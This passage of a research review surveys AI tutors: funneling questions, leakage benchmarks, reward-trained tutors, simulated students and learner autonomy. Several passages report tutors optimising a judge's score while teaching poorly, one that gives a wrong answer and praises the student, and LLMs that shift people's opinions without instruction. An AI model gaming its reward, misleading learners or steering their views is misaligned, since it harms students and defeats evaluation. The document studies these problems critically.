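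A later study by Lee, Yilmaz Soylu and colleagues (2026), *Scaling Socratic Dialogue with Generative AI*, again combined logs with course results. It describes productive engagement as long, detailed exchanges and persistence from one assignment to the next. Persistent students tend to do well in courses anyway, so this finding may be due more to the students than to the tool.

#### Depth instead of length

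Some researchers grade what students say instead of just counting messages, because a student who asks for the answer five times sends more messages than one who explains an idea once. They use a scheme called ICAP, by Michelene Chi, who ran the self-explanation experiments, and Ruth Wylie. Students are passive if they only take in information, active if they do something with it, such as repeating or selecting it, and constructive if they add something of their own, such as an explanation. They are interactive if they and a partner build on each other's ideas over several turns.

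Khan Academy's researchers used a language model to apply similar labels to math tutoring chats. In *Cognitive Engagement in GenAI Tutor Conversations*, Weatherholtz, Hill and colleagues (2025) report that students who engaged more deeply did better on the next problem, though some of this may be because they were still using the tutor on that problem. Khan Academy later raised its engagement measure by about 5% by giving Khanmigo the plain text of the student's chats on the same skill from the previous 24 hours.

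*From Dialogue to Task* (Zhuang, Bakharia and colleagues, 2026) applied ICAP to 829 conversations from 40 university courses. Students used three AI assistants, which helped them write study materials, review classmates' materials, and practice. The assistants explained and gave feedback as well as asking questions. Most conversations were passive or active, but students contributed more of their own ideas when they were writing something. Students who engaged more deeply produced materials that their classmates rated higher, regardless of how often they switched between the chat and the task.

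The study also found that, among passive conversations, students went back to their task more often if they had written a message themselves than if they had only clicked on ready-made requests, which are similar to Khanmigo's suggested prompts. When students talked to the practice assistant after a wrong answer, they made fewer further attempts, but those who did try again were more often right. The conversation may have helped them, or the students who hadn't understood may have given up.

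None of these studies shows that making students say more would teach them more, and in Chi's tutoring experiments it didn't.

### Experts and models answering the same mistake

Researchers can compare tutors' replies more fairly by giving several tutors the same student mistake. *Large Language Models Approach Expert Pedagogical Quality in Math Tutoring* (Abdulsalam and Aroyehun, 2025) analyzes 2,444 replies to 296 elementary and middle school math conversations. An expert tutor and seven language models, the newest from 2024, replied to each conversation, and a novice tutor replied to some. Human raters had scored every reply on whether it identified the mistake, showed where it was, gave guidance and made clear what to do next.

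The expert's replies scored above average, the novice's scored below average, and the larger models scored close to the expert. The models' replies were longer and more polite, but did less to get students to check their answers or explain their reasoning.

Replies got higher ratings when they pressed the student on accuracy (coefficient 0.59), restated what the student had said (0.35) or pressed for reasoning (0.21), as in "Why are you adding 10mph?" Each feature was measured on the same scale. The length of the reply made no detectable difference, and more polite replies got slightly lower ratings. Abdulsalam and Aroyehun contradict themselves on whether the models restated students' words more or less than the expert did.

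The figure for accuracy needs caution for two reasons. First, the researchers used software to detect each feature, and it matched human judgment less well for accuracy. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.83 for restating, 0.79 for reasoning and only 0.61 for accuracy. Second, the rating scheme rewards any reply that points to the mistake, which pressing for accuracy often does.

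That scheme probably undervalues focusing. "How did you get your equation?" would lose points on both criteria, because it neither identifies the mistake in the gate problem nor shows where it is. "Agentic" language, meaning words about intention and action, had the strongest negative link with the ratings (−0.69), and the replies in this dataset that sounded most agentic included "Great try! What was your first step?" An experienced teacher might well ask that question to find out what went wrong. Raters judged each reply alone, so we don't know what students would have said next or whether they would have learned anything.

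### How often AI tutors funnel

An ordinary chatbot rarely funnels students because it mostly gives them explanations or solutions. *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions* (2026) covers 14,637 replies to 203 students in a university course on AI, and more than 95% of those replies explained something or solved the problem. Funneling becomes a concern when a developer tells the model to ask questions.

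No study seems to have measured how often a Socratic AI tutor asks funneling questions and how often it asks focusing ones in conversations with real students, though three studies come close.

Fateen and Mine (2024), in *Developing a Tutoring Dialog Dataset to Optimize LLMs for Educational Use*, ran the classroom model that detects focusing questions on an AI tutor's replies, and it labeled 28% of them as focusing. The rest weren't necessarily funneling, because some may not have contained a question. The tutor discussed reading passages for second to fifth graders with students played by a language model. Fateen and Mine also ran a second model, trained to label what teachers say in math lessons. It found no replies that pressed for reasoning, although focusing questions should do that. The disagreement between the two models suggests that labels learned from math lessons don't work well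 on conversations about reading.

*PIVOT* (Fawzi, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) has seven categories written specifically for tutoring. They include "focusing", such as "Why does that step work?", and "hint/funnelling", such as "Look at the coefficient of *x*." Questions that leave only a word or number to fill in, such as "So *x* equals?", have a separate category. Two people labeled 160 replies and agreed almost perfectly, scoring above 0.88 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Raters of classroom questions agreed much less when distinguishing funneling from focusing. The two studies measured agreement differently, but finer categories and a view of the surrounding conversation probably helped *PIVOT*'s raters.

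Fawzi and colleagues made these labels to control tutors, not to measure how often tutors funnel. Their method pushes a model toward one kind of reply by adding a signal to its internal activity as it writes. At a suitable strength, it produced the intended kind 89% of the time in math conversations. Researchers could use this method to build the two tutors that the missing experiment needs. In a trial with 30 teachers, 22 preferred the conversations they had steered to unsteered ones, though they had adjusted theirs until they were satisfied. The teachers used hints in every situation, so they evidently didn't think narrowing a question was always bad.

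*MUSE* (Cen and Sonkar, 2026) measured whether a tutor accepts a correct approach other than its own, which is the better test of whether it leads the student. The study used 150 programming problems, each with three correct solutions that run at different speeds. A simulated student asked for help and then proposed a correct approach the tutor hadn't recommended. Another language model judged whether the tutor's next reply supported that approach, gave advice that would suit any approach, or steered the student to a different one.

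Four freely available models supported the student or gave general advice in only 28% to 59% of conversations. In one example, a student wants to search a list with two markers that move through it. The tutor acknowledges the idea but sends the student to a faster method with a lookup table. By contrast, Becky's teacher followed her odd calculator method to the end.

When a student's reasoning was sound, three of the four models were more supportive if they first asked a question such as "What have you tried so far?" The largest gain was from 34% to 53%. The tutors tended to interrupt working approaches, and once the student had finished, which was the best time to discuss a faster method, they often stayed with the student's solution.

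These figures don't give an overall rate of funneling. Cen and Sonkar set up the conversations so that the student would disagree with any solution the tutor had suggested, and they judged only a single reply. They also didn't test Khanmigo or the learning modes of the big chatbots. But the models they tested often steered students away from a correct method, which is a clear case of leading.

#### Counting funnels in a real record

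Researchers could answer the question with a record like Khanmigo's. To estimate a rate to within about 5 percentage points, they would need to read roughly 400 conversations chosen at random, because

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 400) ≈ 0.05

The classroom labels would need some changes first. They apply only to replies that contain a question, so raters would have to skip the most directive thing Khanmigo told the student, which was to take another look at the first rectangle. The "hint/funnelling" category would include that instruction.

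Raters would also need to see whole conversations and note who first brought up each step of the solution. In the triangle exchange, Khanmigo brought up the triangle and the student brought up the two rectangles. In the earlier conversation about −4(x − 3) = 20, the tutor brought up every step.

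## Automated tests and simulated students

A few people can label 400 tutoring conversations by hand, but training a tutor takes thousands of them. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained a small model on about 16,000 conversations in 48 hours for roughly $400. One language model played the tutor, another played the student, and a third judged the conversation, with no human students or teachers involved.

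A simulated student is a language model that acts as a learner. A judge, usually also a language model, scores the tutor's conversations with the student using written rules for good tutoring. Developers use this setup to train tutors and to compare finished ones. During training, the tutor does more of whatever the judge rewards, so a badly chosen rule produces a worse tutor as well as a wrong measurement.

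It is hard to write rules that a program can use to judge teaching. In *From Solver to Tutor*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) scored models on six teaching principles, including challenge, explanation and feedback. The leading models did very well on tasks with solutions that a program can check, but struggled to apply the principles. Many automated tests therefore include a check for whether the tutor gives away the answer, which is easier to define.

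### Training a model to stop answering

In *Beyond Direct Answering*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) started from 10,512 questions, such as "Why is the sky blue?", that Chinese children aged 8 to 12 had typed into a science app. Every model they tested, small or large, gave away key scientific terms in its first reply more than 96% of the time. They then trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, in two stages.

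In the first stage, the model learned to imitate example conversations. Wang and colleagues removed 1,601 off-topic questions and picked 134 popular ones that had kept children asking questions. They rebuilt 395 conversations from the app's records and generated another 402, for a total of 797.

The second stage was reinforcement learning, which means training by trial and score. At each point in a conversation, the model wrote eight possible replies. A program scored them, and the training made the better ones more likely in future. Nobody had to write an ideal reply. The score was

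reward = 0.4 × depth + 0.4 × curiosity − 0.2 × disclosure

Depth uses Bloom's taxonomy, a scale of thinking from 1 (remembering) to 6 (creating). A judge places the child's message and the tutor's reply on the scale, and depth is the difference divided by 5. If a child asks for a fact (1) and the tutor asks for a comparison of two explanations (4), depth is 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6. Curiosity runs from 0 to 1 and depends on features of the wording that had gone with follow-up questions in the app's records, such as analogies and rhetorical questions. Disclosure is the share of the question's key terms that the tutor uses before the child does. A reply with a depth of 0.6, a curiosity score of 0.5 and one of four key terms would earn

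0.4 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.39

In the test, each tutor discussed 30 new questions with a simulated child, for up to four rounds per question. A conversation succeeded if the child stated the target idea and the tutor never used a key term.

| Version | Succeeded | Tutor leaked a key term |
|---|---|---|
| Large model, no tutoring instructions | 0% | 96.7% |
| Small model, Socratic prompt only | 30.0% | 30.0% |
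| After example conversations | 50.0% | 26.7% |
| After reinforcement learning, full reward | 43.3% | 23.3% |
| After reinforcement learning, no disclosure penalty | 63.3% | 13.3% |
| Larger model, Socratic prompt and limits on key terms | 40.0% | 6.7% |

The best of the trained versions, which was trained without the penalty for leaking, leaked in 13.3% of conversations. Wang and colleagues suggest that the penalty discouraged scientific words in general, including those a tutor needs for good hints. But this version leaked in four of 30 conversations and the version trained with the full reward leaked in seven (23.3%), so the difference could easily be chance. The best version's true rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 30%. A tutor that was prompted but not trained leaked least, though its simulated children succeeded less often.

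The test finds leaks by matching words, so it can miss an answer given in other words. If the key term for the sky question is "Rayleigh scattering", a tutor could say that air bounces blue light around more than red, then ask why the sky is blue, and the test would find no leak. The simulated child is a language model that can already explain why the sky is blue, so it may state the idea with little help from the tutor.

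### Solve rate against leakage

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues rewarded their tutor for the student's success instead. After each conversation about a math problem, the simulated student tries the problem eight times with the conversation still in view. The reward is the share of correct attempts, minus a penalty λ (lambda) if any judge rejects the conversation for giving too much away or for poor style:

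reward = share correct − λ (if any judge rejects)

Suppose one tutor dictates the solution and the student then gets all eight attempts right, while another guides acceptably and the student gets three right. With λ = 0.5, dictating scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and guiding scores 3 ÷ 8 = 0.375, so the training favors dictating. With λ = 0.75, dictating scores 0.25, so the training favors guiding.

The tutors were tested on 500 new problems. The table shows how much the solve rate, which is how often the simulated student got the problem right, rose after tutoring.

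| Tutor | Rise in solve rate (points) | Conversations with a leak |
|---|---|---|
| Trained, λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| Trained, λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| Trained, λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| Trained, λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |
| GPT-4o with a tutoring prompt | 33.1 | 35.2% |
| Google's LearnLM 2.0 | 4.3 | 0.9% |

A higher penalty generally meant fewer leaks and fewer solved problems, but the tutor leaked more often with λ = 1 (18.4% of conversations) than with λ = 0.75.

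Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between student success and teaching quality. But the simulated student solves the same problem with the conversation in front of it, so it can copy an answer the tutor revealed. High school students in Turkey solved more practice problems with a chatbot that gave answers, then did worse on the exam. A tutor whose students solve fewer problems might teach more or might leave them stuck, and this test can't distinguish the two. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues note that measuring learning would require a later test on new problems, and that they haven't tried their tutors with real students.

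One conversation they print as an example of good guidance shows that a tutor can look Socratic while doing little to guide the student. In the problem, someone means to square a number but presses the square root key and gets 9, so the number was 81 and the correct answer is 6,561. The tutor, trained with λ = 0.75, says that the original number must be 9² and asks what 9² is. The student says 81. The tutor then wrongly says that the correct answer would have been 81, adds that "we're not giving the answer away", and asks for the answer. The student says 81 again, and the tutor congratulates the student on working it out alone.

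In a conversation printed as a bad example, another model acting as the tutor lectures the student, chooses every step and gives away the answer, 6,561, which is wrong. One conversation doesn't show how often this happens, but the untrained model behind the tutor could solve only 66% of the problems by itself, so wrong guidance can't have been rare.

### Checking replies before students see them

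Students can often coax the answer out of a tutor whose only safeguard is its prompt. Pisan (2026), in *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer*, describes a tutor for two university programming courses that checks replies before the student sees them. It sorts help into eight levels:

- 0: encourage the student
- 1: restate the problem
- 2: point to the relevant concept
- 3: ask a leading question about the very next step
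- 4: describe the approach in words
- 5: work through a different problem
- 6: give an outline of the code with key lines blank
- 7: show the full solution

Before each reply, a program sets the highest level of help allowed, using the student's record but not the student's message. Students who have mastered less get a higher limit, which makes the help a form of scaffolding. The tutor model then writes a reply, and a separate program removes any solution code. If the reply is risky, a judge model compares it with the limit and can send it back for one rewrite. If the rewrite still contains solution code, the student gets a standard pointer instead.

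Pisan tested the system with scripted students and required at least 95% of replies to stay within the limit on help under pressure. The judge also had to send back no more than 5% of replies to honest requests for help, because students who get too little help may go back to an ordinary chatbot. After several rounds of fixes, the tutor met these and two other requirements. Each fix exposed a subtler kind of excessive help. The tutor first gave whole solutions, then named the exact bug, then quoted general facts too freely. Pisan makes no claim about whether the tutor improves learning.

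A leading question is level 3, below a plain description of the approach. If the limit is 3, the tutor may ask a leading question about each step in turn until the program is finished. Every reply would be within the limit, even though the tutor had chosen every step.

### What a leakage test lets through

*EduFair-Bench* (Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI tutors treat students differently according to gender, immigration background, first language or family income. A simulated student talks with each tutor about math, physics and chemistry problems, and a judge model scores every reply.

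Three people also labeled 180 replies, using rules that Zhao and colleagues refined over four workshops. A reply counts as a leak if it states the answer or a key step, but not if it "asks a question or gives a directional hint without revealing the answer".

A funneling tutor can pass under these rules. The tutor that led a student through −4(x − 3) = 20 asked what −4 times −3 is, then what is left after taking 12 from 20, then what 8 divided by −4 is. The first and third questions contain only numbers from the problem or the student's replies, so neither is a leak. A strict rater might object to the second because it tells the student to subtract.

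All three questions would also earn credit for scaffolding, since each asks for a specific calculation that moves the student toward the solution. Zhao and colleagues' example of scaffolding is a tutor who asks for 50 ÷ 60 and then asks the student to multiply the result by 12.

The judge model had stricter instructions. It was to count a leak whenever it was in doubt, and to count hints so specific that "only one next thought is possible". This could catch funneling, but it would also flag many fair questions, because the judge could clear only questions with no subject content. In the fence problem, "Which part of your equation shows the gate?" might fail because it mentions the gate. "How did you get your equation?" would pass, but it would probably lose points on a separate score for recognizing mistakes, for which Zhao and colleagues reject "Can you go through your steps again?" as too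 general.

The judge's leakage labels matched the human ones fairly closely, scoring 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement. Since the two sets of rules differ mostly on narrow questions, either the sample contained few of these or the judge didn't fully apply its stricter instructions.

The fairness results are another reason for caution about training to a score. In all three subjects, Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues' trained model, one of the five tutors, differed more in how it treated students with different first languages than its base model did. In math, the gap rose from 0.07 to 0.14, and Zhao and colleagues consider 0.10 large enough to matter. The training reward did not account for how the tutor treats different students.

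### Rules that could catch funneling

In *MathTutorBench*, Macina, Daheim and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to score tutors' replies, using pairs labelled with the better reply. On 482 new pairs, it preferred an expert's reply to a novice's 84% of the time, while general language models acting as judges did so less than 70% of the time. Experts tended to use hints and questions where novices gave the answer, so the score is good at distinguishing these two kinds of reply.

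It is worse at telling a good question from a poor one. In one problem, 24 people get two sandwiches each, every sandwich uses one mini croissant, and 12 croissants cost $8, so the answer is $32. The student multiplies 24 by 2 to get 48 sandwiches, then wrongly assumes each needs two croissants and gets $64. A tutor that asked how many croissants each sandwich requires scored 7.66. A tutor that asked why the student had multiplied 24 by 2 scored 7.47, although that step was right. A reply that praised the wrong answer scored −5.09.

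The question about croissants is sensible because it directly addresses the mistake, but it asks only for a single number, and it scored the same as a request for an explanation. The highest-scoring quarter of novices' replies included a yes-or-no question about whether the digit in the tens place is below 5. A tutor that asked only questions with such short answers could score very well.

Fawzi and colleagues come closer with their seven categories of replies, which count hints and funneling questions as revealing the answer, along with direct statements and fill-in questions. One of their fill-in questions, "So 12 divided by 4 is?", is almost the same as asking for 8 divided by −4. All three questions about the equation would therefore count as revealing the answer. Four researchers worked on both this scheme and *EduFair-Bench*, so even one group can define revealing the answer in two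 ways.

A language model's labels for the seven categories agreed almost perfectly with people's (above 0.89), so a developer could penalize funneling during training as easily as leakage. But penalizing every narrow question would also penalize the ones that help students who are stuck. A better rule would cover several replies in a row and penalize a tutor that keeps asking narrow questions after the student has begun to answer well.

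*Discerning minds or generic tutors?* (2025) scores whether a tutor's questions respond to the learner's current state. This should identify tutors that ask everyone the same prepared questions, but it may miss funneling tutors, which also respond to the learner by making the next question easier.

*SocraticRepair* (Kopytskyi, Seyedebrahimi and Yang, 2026) uses a stricter rule for ending a conversation. Its tutor, which helps students fix faulty programs, first lists three to eight things the student should understand or repair. It may stop only when the student has shown each of them and the code passes its tests, so a student led to working code by small hints would still have to show the understanding on the list. In 159 simulated conversations, the trained tutor scored higher than GPT-4o on step-by-step guidance and on asking questions that draw out explanations, and it gave away fewer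 solutions.

Their simulated students are a weak point, however. In the training conversations, the kind of reply a student gave was chosen at random. An "uncertain" student replied correctly 30% of the time, whatever the tutor had asked, so asking a better question couldn't make a correct reply more likely.

### How realistic simulated students are

*StudentSim* (2026) reviews the evidence on simulated students. They differ from real ones in how often they solve problems and in the kinds of errors they make. Teachers find them too attentive, emotionally flat, too polished in their language, and inconsistent from one message to the next.

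*Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (2026) compared simulated students with real students in 2,000 conversations with human tutors. It was difficult to make the models follow the usual pattern of human learning, in which errors fall quickly at first and then more slowly with practice.

Most of these faults make a tutor that funnels students toward the answer look better than it is. In the Tennessee trial, students often ignored Khanmigo after a mistake or answered "idk", whereas an attentive simulated student answers every question. A model that already knows the math can also follow a series of small steps and then solve the problem, which makes the steps look as if they taught something. Adak and colleagues call this kind of flaw competence leakage. They also warn against circular tests, in which the judge gives high scores to whatever the simulated student responds to.

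To detect funneling, a simulated student would have to be able to answer "What is −4 times −3?" and still fail to solve the next equation. That requires limits on what it knows and on what a conversation can teach it. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) argues more generally that a simulation is valid only if its designers state what the learner knows and how that changes. *StudentSim* instead trains each simulated student on one real learner's records, then tests it on records from the same learner that it hasn't seen.

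### From simulation to a Dutch tutoring platform

In *Learning to Prompt*, Chang, Hogan and colleagues (2026) tested a tutor first on simulated students and then on real ones. They worked with Futurewhiz, a Dutch company whose platform already had a Socratic tutor for high school students. They wrote 20 prompts with different teaching styles and trained a program, called a router, to choose one based on the subject and topic. One prompt has the student teach the subject to the AI, and another has the AI act as a warm coach who goes step by step.

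A judge model scored each conversation on 14 yes-or-no features, such as whether the tutor scaffolded and whether the student showed understanding. Chang and colleagues gave more weight to features that had correlated with better learning outcomes in a set of human-labeled conversations.

With simulated students, the router averaged 0.694 and the company's existing prompt averaged 0.647, a difference far too large to be chance. In 656 conversations with 359 real students in March and April 2026, the router averaged 0.565 and the existing prompt averaged 0.569, with no detectable difference between them.

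The existing prompt's score fell by 0.078 from simulated to real students, more than the router's lead of 0.047 in simulation. Real students' conversations scored about as well as those of the "unmotivated" simulated students (0.544) and far below those of the "motivated" ones (0.733). In simulation, the router often selected the prompt that asks students to teach the AI, but after a few weeks with real students it selected the step-by-step coach most often.

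The two tests also differed in the router's training. For the live test, Chang and colleagues gave the router only an eighth of the simulated training, so that it wouldn't adapt too closely to simulated students, and then updated it with data from real conversations. The live router may simply have been less well trained.

Both tests also relied on the judge's score, which doesn't measure learning. Conversations that led to a practice exercise scored higher on average (0.599) than the others (0.560). But students went on to an exercise about equally often with the router in its normal setting (19.1%) and with the existing prompt (19.6%). Too few students did the exercises to show whether higher-scoring conversations led to more correct answers.

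### How many studies measured learning

Adak and colleagues audited 88 studies and found that few tested learning. Thirty-four (38.6%) measured a later outcome, but that could be as little as whether the student solved the problem at hand. Ten studies measured what real people had learned, and only one of those tested transfer or memory after a delay.

Some of the 88 studies set out only to build a better judge or simulated student, so these figures aren't failure rates. But 62 of the 88 gave their tutor an explicit teaching approach, such as Socratic questioning, and only ten of those tested whether real people learned from it.

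## What questioning tutors do to learner autonomy

A tutor could raise a student's test scores and still leave the student unable to study without it. That would be a loss of learner autonomy, which is a student's control over his or her own learning, including when to seek help, how to proceed and what to conclude. Researchers who write about autonomy mean at least four different things by it:

- Feeling in control is the student's sense of choosing what to do. Researchers measure it with questionnaires and interviews.
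- Deciding when to seek help includes deciding what to ask for. Researchers count students' requests, or let students decide in one group and a program decide in another.
- Managing without the tutor means being able and willing to do the work alone. Researchers take the tutor away and see how many problems students solve and how many they skip.
- Reaching one's own conclusion means that a student's final view comes from the student's own reasoning. Researchers ask for people's opinions before and after a conversation, which shows whether a view changed but not whether the person had good reasons for changing it.

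A student can have one of these without the others. The tutor in the gate conversation was friendly and gave no orders, so the participant may well have felt in control, even though the tutor had chosen the method. A student whose tutor refuses to explain may feel controlled but still manage better alone a month later.

### Feeling in control

Reeve and Jang (2006), in *What Teachers Say and Do to Support Students’ Autonomy*, put trainee teachers into 72 pairs and randomly assigned one person in each pair to be the teacher and the other the student. The teacher had ten minutes to help the student with a puzzle whose pieces fit together into three-dimensional shapes. Afterward, the student rated nine statements, such as "While puzzle solving, I felt free", from 1 to 7. Raters watched videos of the sessions and recorded what the teacher did.

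| What the teacher did | Correlation with the student's sense of autonomy |
|---|---|
| Encouraged the student | 0.42 |
| Let the student work in his or her own way | 0.36 |
| Gave hints when the student seemed stuck | 0.33 |
| Gave orders | −0.29 |
| Stated a solution before the student could find it | −0.39 |
| Asked controlling questions | −0.48 |

Controlling questions are orders phrased as questions, such as "Can you move it like I showed you?" Students felt less free with teachers who asked such questions, and the link was at least as strong as it was with teachers who gave plain orders or solutions. Some leading questions take the same form, such as one that states the whole gate equation and ends with "don't we?"

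The teachers asked controlling questions less than once per session on average, so a few sessions probably account for much of the correlation. Reeve and Jang also point out that the influence could run in either direction. A student's loss of interest may make a teacher more controlling.

*Help Me, But Don't Track Me* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 330 students in grades 7 to 11 at three Chinese public schools about AI tutors for math. Asked what a tutor should do when they are stuck, 65.6% chose hints that would let them continue thinking, and only 3.0% chose the correct answer. But just 13.9% wanted the tutor to ask what they didn't understand, the option closest to a focusing question, so the survey is better evidence for hints than for Socratic questioning.

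The students were less sure about tutors that notice a problem and step in. On a scale of 1 to 5, they rated such help 3.50 for helpfulness and 2.85 for annoyance, and those who found it more annoying were less willing to accept it. About half (52.4%) wanted small hints first and more help only if needed, while 24.2% wanted help only when they asked. Three quarters would let a tutor see the steps of their solutions, but only 34.8% would let it track their attention. In the school trials, tutors that started the conversation tended to do better than those that waited, so about a quarter of these students would turn down the approach that seems to work best.

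Interviews give more detail about fewer people. Nahar (2025) ran a focus group with 14 final-year business students who had tried a chatbot that commented on their coursework drafts by asking questions. They said it made them engage more deeply with their work than chatbots that simply answer, but they preferred feedback from their human tutors. Student teachers Degen interviewed said the Socratic chatbot motivated them to think independently. A group of 14 can reveal a reaction the researchers hadn't thought of, but it can't show how common that reaction is.

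### What students can report about themselves

Students are the best source on whether a tutor felt pushy, but a much worse one on how much they learned. In the Turkish trial, students who practiced with the chatbot that gave answers thought they had learned as much as everyone else but did worse on the exam, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Students with the chatbot that gave hints thought they had done significantly better than the others but only matched students without AI. Participants in Asher's fence experiment also overrated their Socratic tutor relative to their test results.

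Surveys about habits are also limited because people describe the student they would like to be. Almost none of the Chinese students said they wanted the answer, but most people with an unrestricted chatbot in the nuclear safety experiment asked for it, and some students in Tennessee demanded it from Khanmigo. These were different people with different tasks, so both results can be true. A student may also prefer hints in general but want the answer when homework is due in ten minutes. The Chinese survey was anonymous, but the invitations came through teachers, which may have encouraged respectable replies.

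Researchers can compare the help students say they want with the help they then ask for. In *Regulating the AI Tutor* (2026), 98 German ninth graders chose their goals from eight options, including final solutions and hints without answers, before chatting with an AI tutor about math. Their messages can show whether students who chose hints went on to ask for solutions.

*HelpCoach* (2026) describes a program that coaches people on when to ask an AI for help as they solve problems. On questionnaires about effort, help-seeking and how they monitor their own thinking, its users changed no more than a comparison group did. But in their comments they described clear benefits, and one liked being able to get unstuck and still learn. The questionnaires may not have been sensitive enough to detect a small change after a short study, or the users may have praised the program to be kind to the researchers.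 Neither kind of self-report can establish whether people chose better moments to ask.

### Deciding when to seek help

*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of help-seeking. In instrumental help-seeking, students ask for just enough information to continue solving the problem themselves, as in "Why is it +12?" In executive help-seeking, they want someone else to complete the problem or the next step, as in "just tell me x."

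A trial with chess players tested the effect of letting students choose when to get help. Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani recruited 216 chess club members, about half of them 18 or younger (Glessmer, 2026, *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*). Both Bastanis also worked on the Turkish trial. For 12 weeks, the players practiced at home against a chess program set to their level. The app alerted every player to critical positions, where there was a best move to find (Poulidis, *Research platform overview*). One randomly chosen group could also press a button that revealed the move.

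Poulidis reports in INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* that players with a button that revealed the move improved by 30%, while players without it improved by 64%. Players with the button did better during practice games but worse when they later played without help. They pressed it about five times per game in the first week and 11 times per game by the twelfth. The lost learning came from positions that were hard but within the player's reach. Revealing the move made little difference in very easy or very hard positions.

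The players with the button also finished 24% fewer practice games. If improvement were proportional to the number of games, that alone would have reduced their gain to

0.76 × 64% ≈ 49%

The remaining drop, from 49% to 30%, would then have come from what they did during the games, most likely from not working out the moves.

The players knew they were relying on the button too much. Many said that pressing it made the training less rewarding, but they pressed it more and more. Players who had spent more hours on chess before the trial lost less from having the button, but strong players lost as much as beginners.

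The button gave players answers as well as more control, so the trial can't separate the effects of the two. A button that brought up a question might have done less harm, but players might also have ignored it. In Tennessee, where pressing a button brought up questions, students seldom messaged Khanmigo after a mistake. Chess club members and remedial math students differ in many ways, but both results are consistent with students asking for help often when they expect an answer and seldom when they expect more work.

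*AIED's Unfinished Mission* (2026), an essay on the field of AI in education, argues that having choices is different from having agency, which also requires the ability to make good decisions and carry them out. By that definition, the button gave the chess players more choices but not more agency. The essay cites an experiment with a learning game in which students with moderate control learned more than students with none or a lot.

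### Managing without the tutor

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomized experiments on what people do when AI help is removed. In the first, US adults recruited online worked on 12 fraction problems, such as 5/6 − 1/3. Some had GPT-5 in a sidebar, with each problem and its solution in the prompt, so they could get the answer by typing "answer?". The AI was then removed without warning, and everyone was given three more problems to do alone. Participants could skip any problem, and neither skipping nor a wrong answer affected their pay. The researchers therefore treat skipping as a sign of giving up.

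The second experiment repeated the first with a pretest, and the third used reading questions from practice materials for the SAT, a US college admissions test. The table shows the results on the last three problems, which nobody had help with.

| Experiment | Solved, after AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, 305 people | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
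| Fractions with pretest, 585 people | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading, 168 people | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first result is probably too large. The researchers removed people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but someone who couldn't do fractions could pass that test by copying from GPT-5. This removed 43 of the 163 people in the group without AI but only six of the 191 in the AI group, which left more weak participants in the AI group. The pretest in the second experiment fixed this, and the gap in problems solved fell from 17 points to 6. The 6-point gap is still larger than chance would usually produce, but the difference in skipping is not.

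The most useful result for questioning tutors is that people who asked the AI for hints did better on the last problems than people who asked for answers in the second experiment. Of the 308 people who had the AI, 189 said they mainly asked for answers, 82 asked for hints or clarification, and 37 didn't use it. Those who asked for answers solved 65% of the last problems and skipped 13%. Those who asked for hints solved 76% and skipped 5%, about the same as people who had never had AI.

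This suggests that hints don't do the damage that answers do, but participants chose how to use the AI. The 37 who ignored it solved 89% of the last problems, 12 percentage points more than the group that never had it, although neither group had received help from AI. The people who ignored the AI were probably better at fractions or more determined, which the three easy pretest questions didn't pick up. The gap between people who asked for hints and people who asked for answers may have a similar cause.

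Liu and colleagues didn't test a Socratic chatbot. They call it an important open question whether one could help people without making them give up sooner, but they expect such tools to help only "at the margins", because other AI will still offer to do the work. They tested people immediately after sessions of about 15 minutes. They cite a trial described in *ChatGPT as Cognitive Crutch* as showing a lasting loss. In that trial, students studied with ChatGPT or by traditional methods and took a surprise test 45 days later.

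The Turkish trial and the robotics course tested tutors that withhold answers, but neither measured how soon students gave up on a hard problem.

### Reaching one's own conclusion

Students can't check an opinion with numbers as they can an equation, so it matters whether an AI's questions can change what people think.

An early experiment, *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2023), presented this power as a benefit. In it, 204 people judged whether statements were logically sound. An AI system explained the reasoning to one group, put it as a question to another, and gave a third no feedback. People who got questions were better than both other groups at spotting flawed statements. MIT Media Lab's *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking* adds that the questions made people more inclined to check information elsewhere before deciding,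 which is a good sign for independent judgment.

The questions could be quite leading, though. Business Digest's *Don't believe everything AI tells you* gives the example of a statement that violent video games cause aggression because one player had stabbed another after losing. The AI asked whether one aggressive player means that anyone who plays such a game will be aggressive. This question picks out the faulty step and makes "no" the obvious answer. The AI in the experiment was always right, so a person who just took the cue would have done as well as one who thought it through. The experiment didn't test what happens when the AI is wrong, and the language models of 2023 were much worse at conversation than current ones.

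Later studies looked at longer conversations about opinions. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), LLMs discussing a debatable issue used probing questions, such as "What are your thoughts on ...?", more than any other tactic. These questions had a 45% success rate in shifting people's stance, compared with 50% for logical arguments, and 31% of users rated the questions persuasive. Such questions may change minds because people who have to put a view into words notice its weak points. The figures don't isolate the effect of the questions, because a conversation usually mixes several tactics.

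*The AI's Poker Face* (2026) reports that an LLM can also change people's opinions without being instructed to persuade them. People who discussed an issue aloud with an LLM changed their opinions more than people who had no such conversation, whose views hardly changed. Writing "do not push an opinion" into a tutor's prompt may therefore not be enough to keep it neutral.

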